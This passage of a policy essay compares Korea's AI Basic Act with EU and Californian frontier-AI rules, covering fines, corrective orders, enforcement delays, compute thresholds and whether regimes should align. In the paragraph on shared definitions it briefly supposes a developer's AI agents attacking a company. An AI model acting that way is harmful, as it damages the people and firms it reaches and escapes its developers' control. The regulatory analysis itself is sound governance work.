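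Korea's fine is both small and indirect. Bae, Kim & Lee give three examples of conduct that can lead to one: not telling users that a product uses AI, not appointing a domestic representative, and not complying with a corrective order. Failing to assess a frontier model's risks isn't among them. The ministry would apparently first have to find the failure and order the developer to correct it, and could fine the developer only if it ignored the order.

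The order itself is a stronger deterrent than the fine. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says MSIT can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. A company with a million Korean customers would lose far more from a week's suspension than from the largest fine. It is less clear how the ministry would make a foreign company obey, since the penalty for defying the order is again at most 30 million won. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign company that has received such a fine may also have to appoint a domestic representative, which would at least give the ministry a contact in the country. Most large companies will comply anyway, because they have customers, offices and a reputation to protect in Korea.

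Korea will not collect even this small fine before late January 2027. In October 2025 the technology trade association CCIA (2025) complained that the decree and some 400 pages of guidelines would not be final before December, weeks before the Act took effect. It asked the government to delay enforcement by at least six months and preferably a year. Companies got the full year, but only for fines, and the ministry can already request data, carry out inspections and issue corrective orders. The grace period fits what the International Trade Administration calls the ministry's "minimum regulation" approach.

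These differences affect how much alignment achieves. Even if two governments adopted identical text, a company would take much more care over the version that could cost it €300 million. If the company has only enough good testers to prepare one file properly, it will prepare the one for the EU. Korea would then benefit from the EU's enforcement without any of its own, provided that the ministry sees the results.

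### Should the regimes align further?

The usual argument for aligning the regimes is that it saves money, and the shared tests show how much it can save. Saving experts' time matters more, because few people can judge whether a model helps to make a biological weapon. If three governments each ask these experts for a slightly different version of the same study, they have less time to do a better one.

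Alignment also lets regulators adopt good practices that would have taken them years to develop. The ministry in Seoul can adopt the Code's requirements on elicitation or external evaluators without repeating the long debates that produced them. Common terms would also help regulators communicate. For example, a shared definition of "serious incident" would help officials exchange information faster if OpenAI's agents attacked a company with users in all three jurisdictions.

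The best argument against copying now is that the methods are immature. The Code requires an appropriate safety margin, but nobody knows how large that margin should be. Estimates from risk models for cyberattacks can differ by a factor of ten depending on whom the modellers ask. A country that writes today's methods into a binding notice may still be using them in five years, after the EU has replaced them. Copying can also give a method undue authority, because a rule that appears in three countries looks like a consensus even if two of them took it from the third.

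Three governments with the same list of risks would also overlook the same harms, much as two filters trained on the same examples tend to miss the same attacks. For example, California's definition leaves out the agent's faulty repairs, while the Korean guideline covers them as errors and the EU's open search may find them. A company that operates in all three places therefore has to consider the repairs, but it wouldn't have to if all three governments had adopted California's definition.

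A third worry is that agreement tends to settle on the weakest duty, and the risk is greatest where one filing replaces another. If each authority accepted the others' files without conditions, the hypothetical company would prepare whichever was easiest, and the strictest authority would not get the information it had asked for. California's rule on federal incident reports avoids this by requiring substantial equivalence, and any agreement with Korea or the EU would need the same condition.

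Kim and Omar (2025) also make a criticism specific to Korea. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, they argue that compute thresholds and reporting duties burden companies with paperwork more than they make them accountable. They have a point about the filings. A document that arrives in Seoul three months after a decision improves safety only if someone there has the time and skill to question it, and the ministry can do little about a bad answer except issue an order. But accountability still depends on the paperwork, because without it the ministry wouldn't know what to order.

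Korea's training-compute threshold is easier to criticise. Korea chose the American figure of 10^26 instead of the European 10^25, so its duties apply only to the very largest models. If no Korean company has yet trained one, the rules bind only foreign developers, whose home governments are likely to object. A Korean model trained with half the threshold amount of computation is exempt, however dangerous it is. The most capable models that Koreans use may well be foreign, though, and a rule that covers those models covers much of the present risk, although it will cover less as smaller models improve.

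These objections are stronger against common limits and common lists of risks than against sharing evidence. If an agent completes three of ten practice attacks, that result is the same in every country, and a Korean official can use the record even if Korea would accept less risk than the EU. The members of the international measurement network, including the EU, the United States and Korea, have already begun to agree on how to run and report automated tests.

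Before it finishes its notice, MSIT could decide to accept the Code's Model Report as a developer's Korean submission, with quarterly updates and a short annex on errors, bias and anything specific to Korean users. Companies would have one fewer set of documents to prepare. The ministry would receive considerably more than it seems to request in its own guideline, including the safety margin and the external evaluators' reports. It could still decide that a risk the AI Office had tolerated was too high for Korea.
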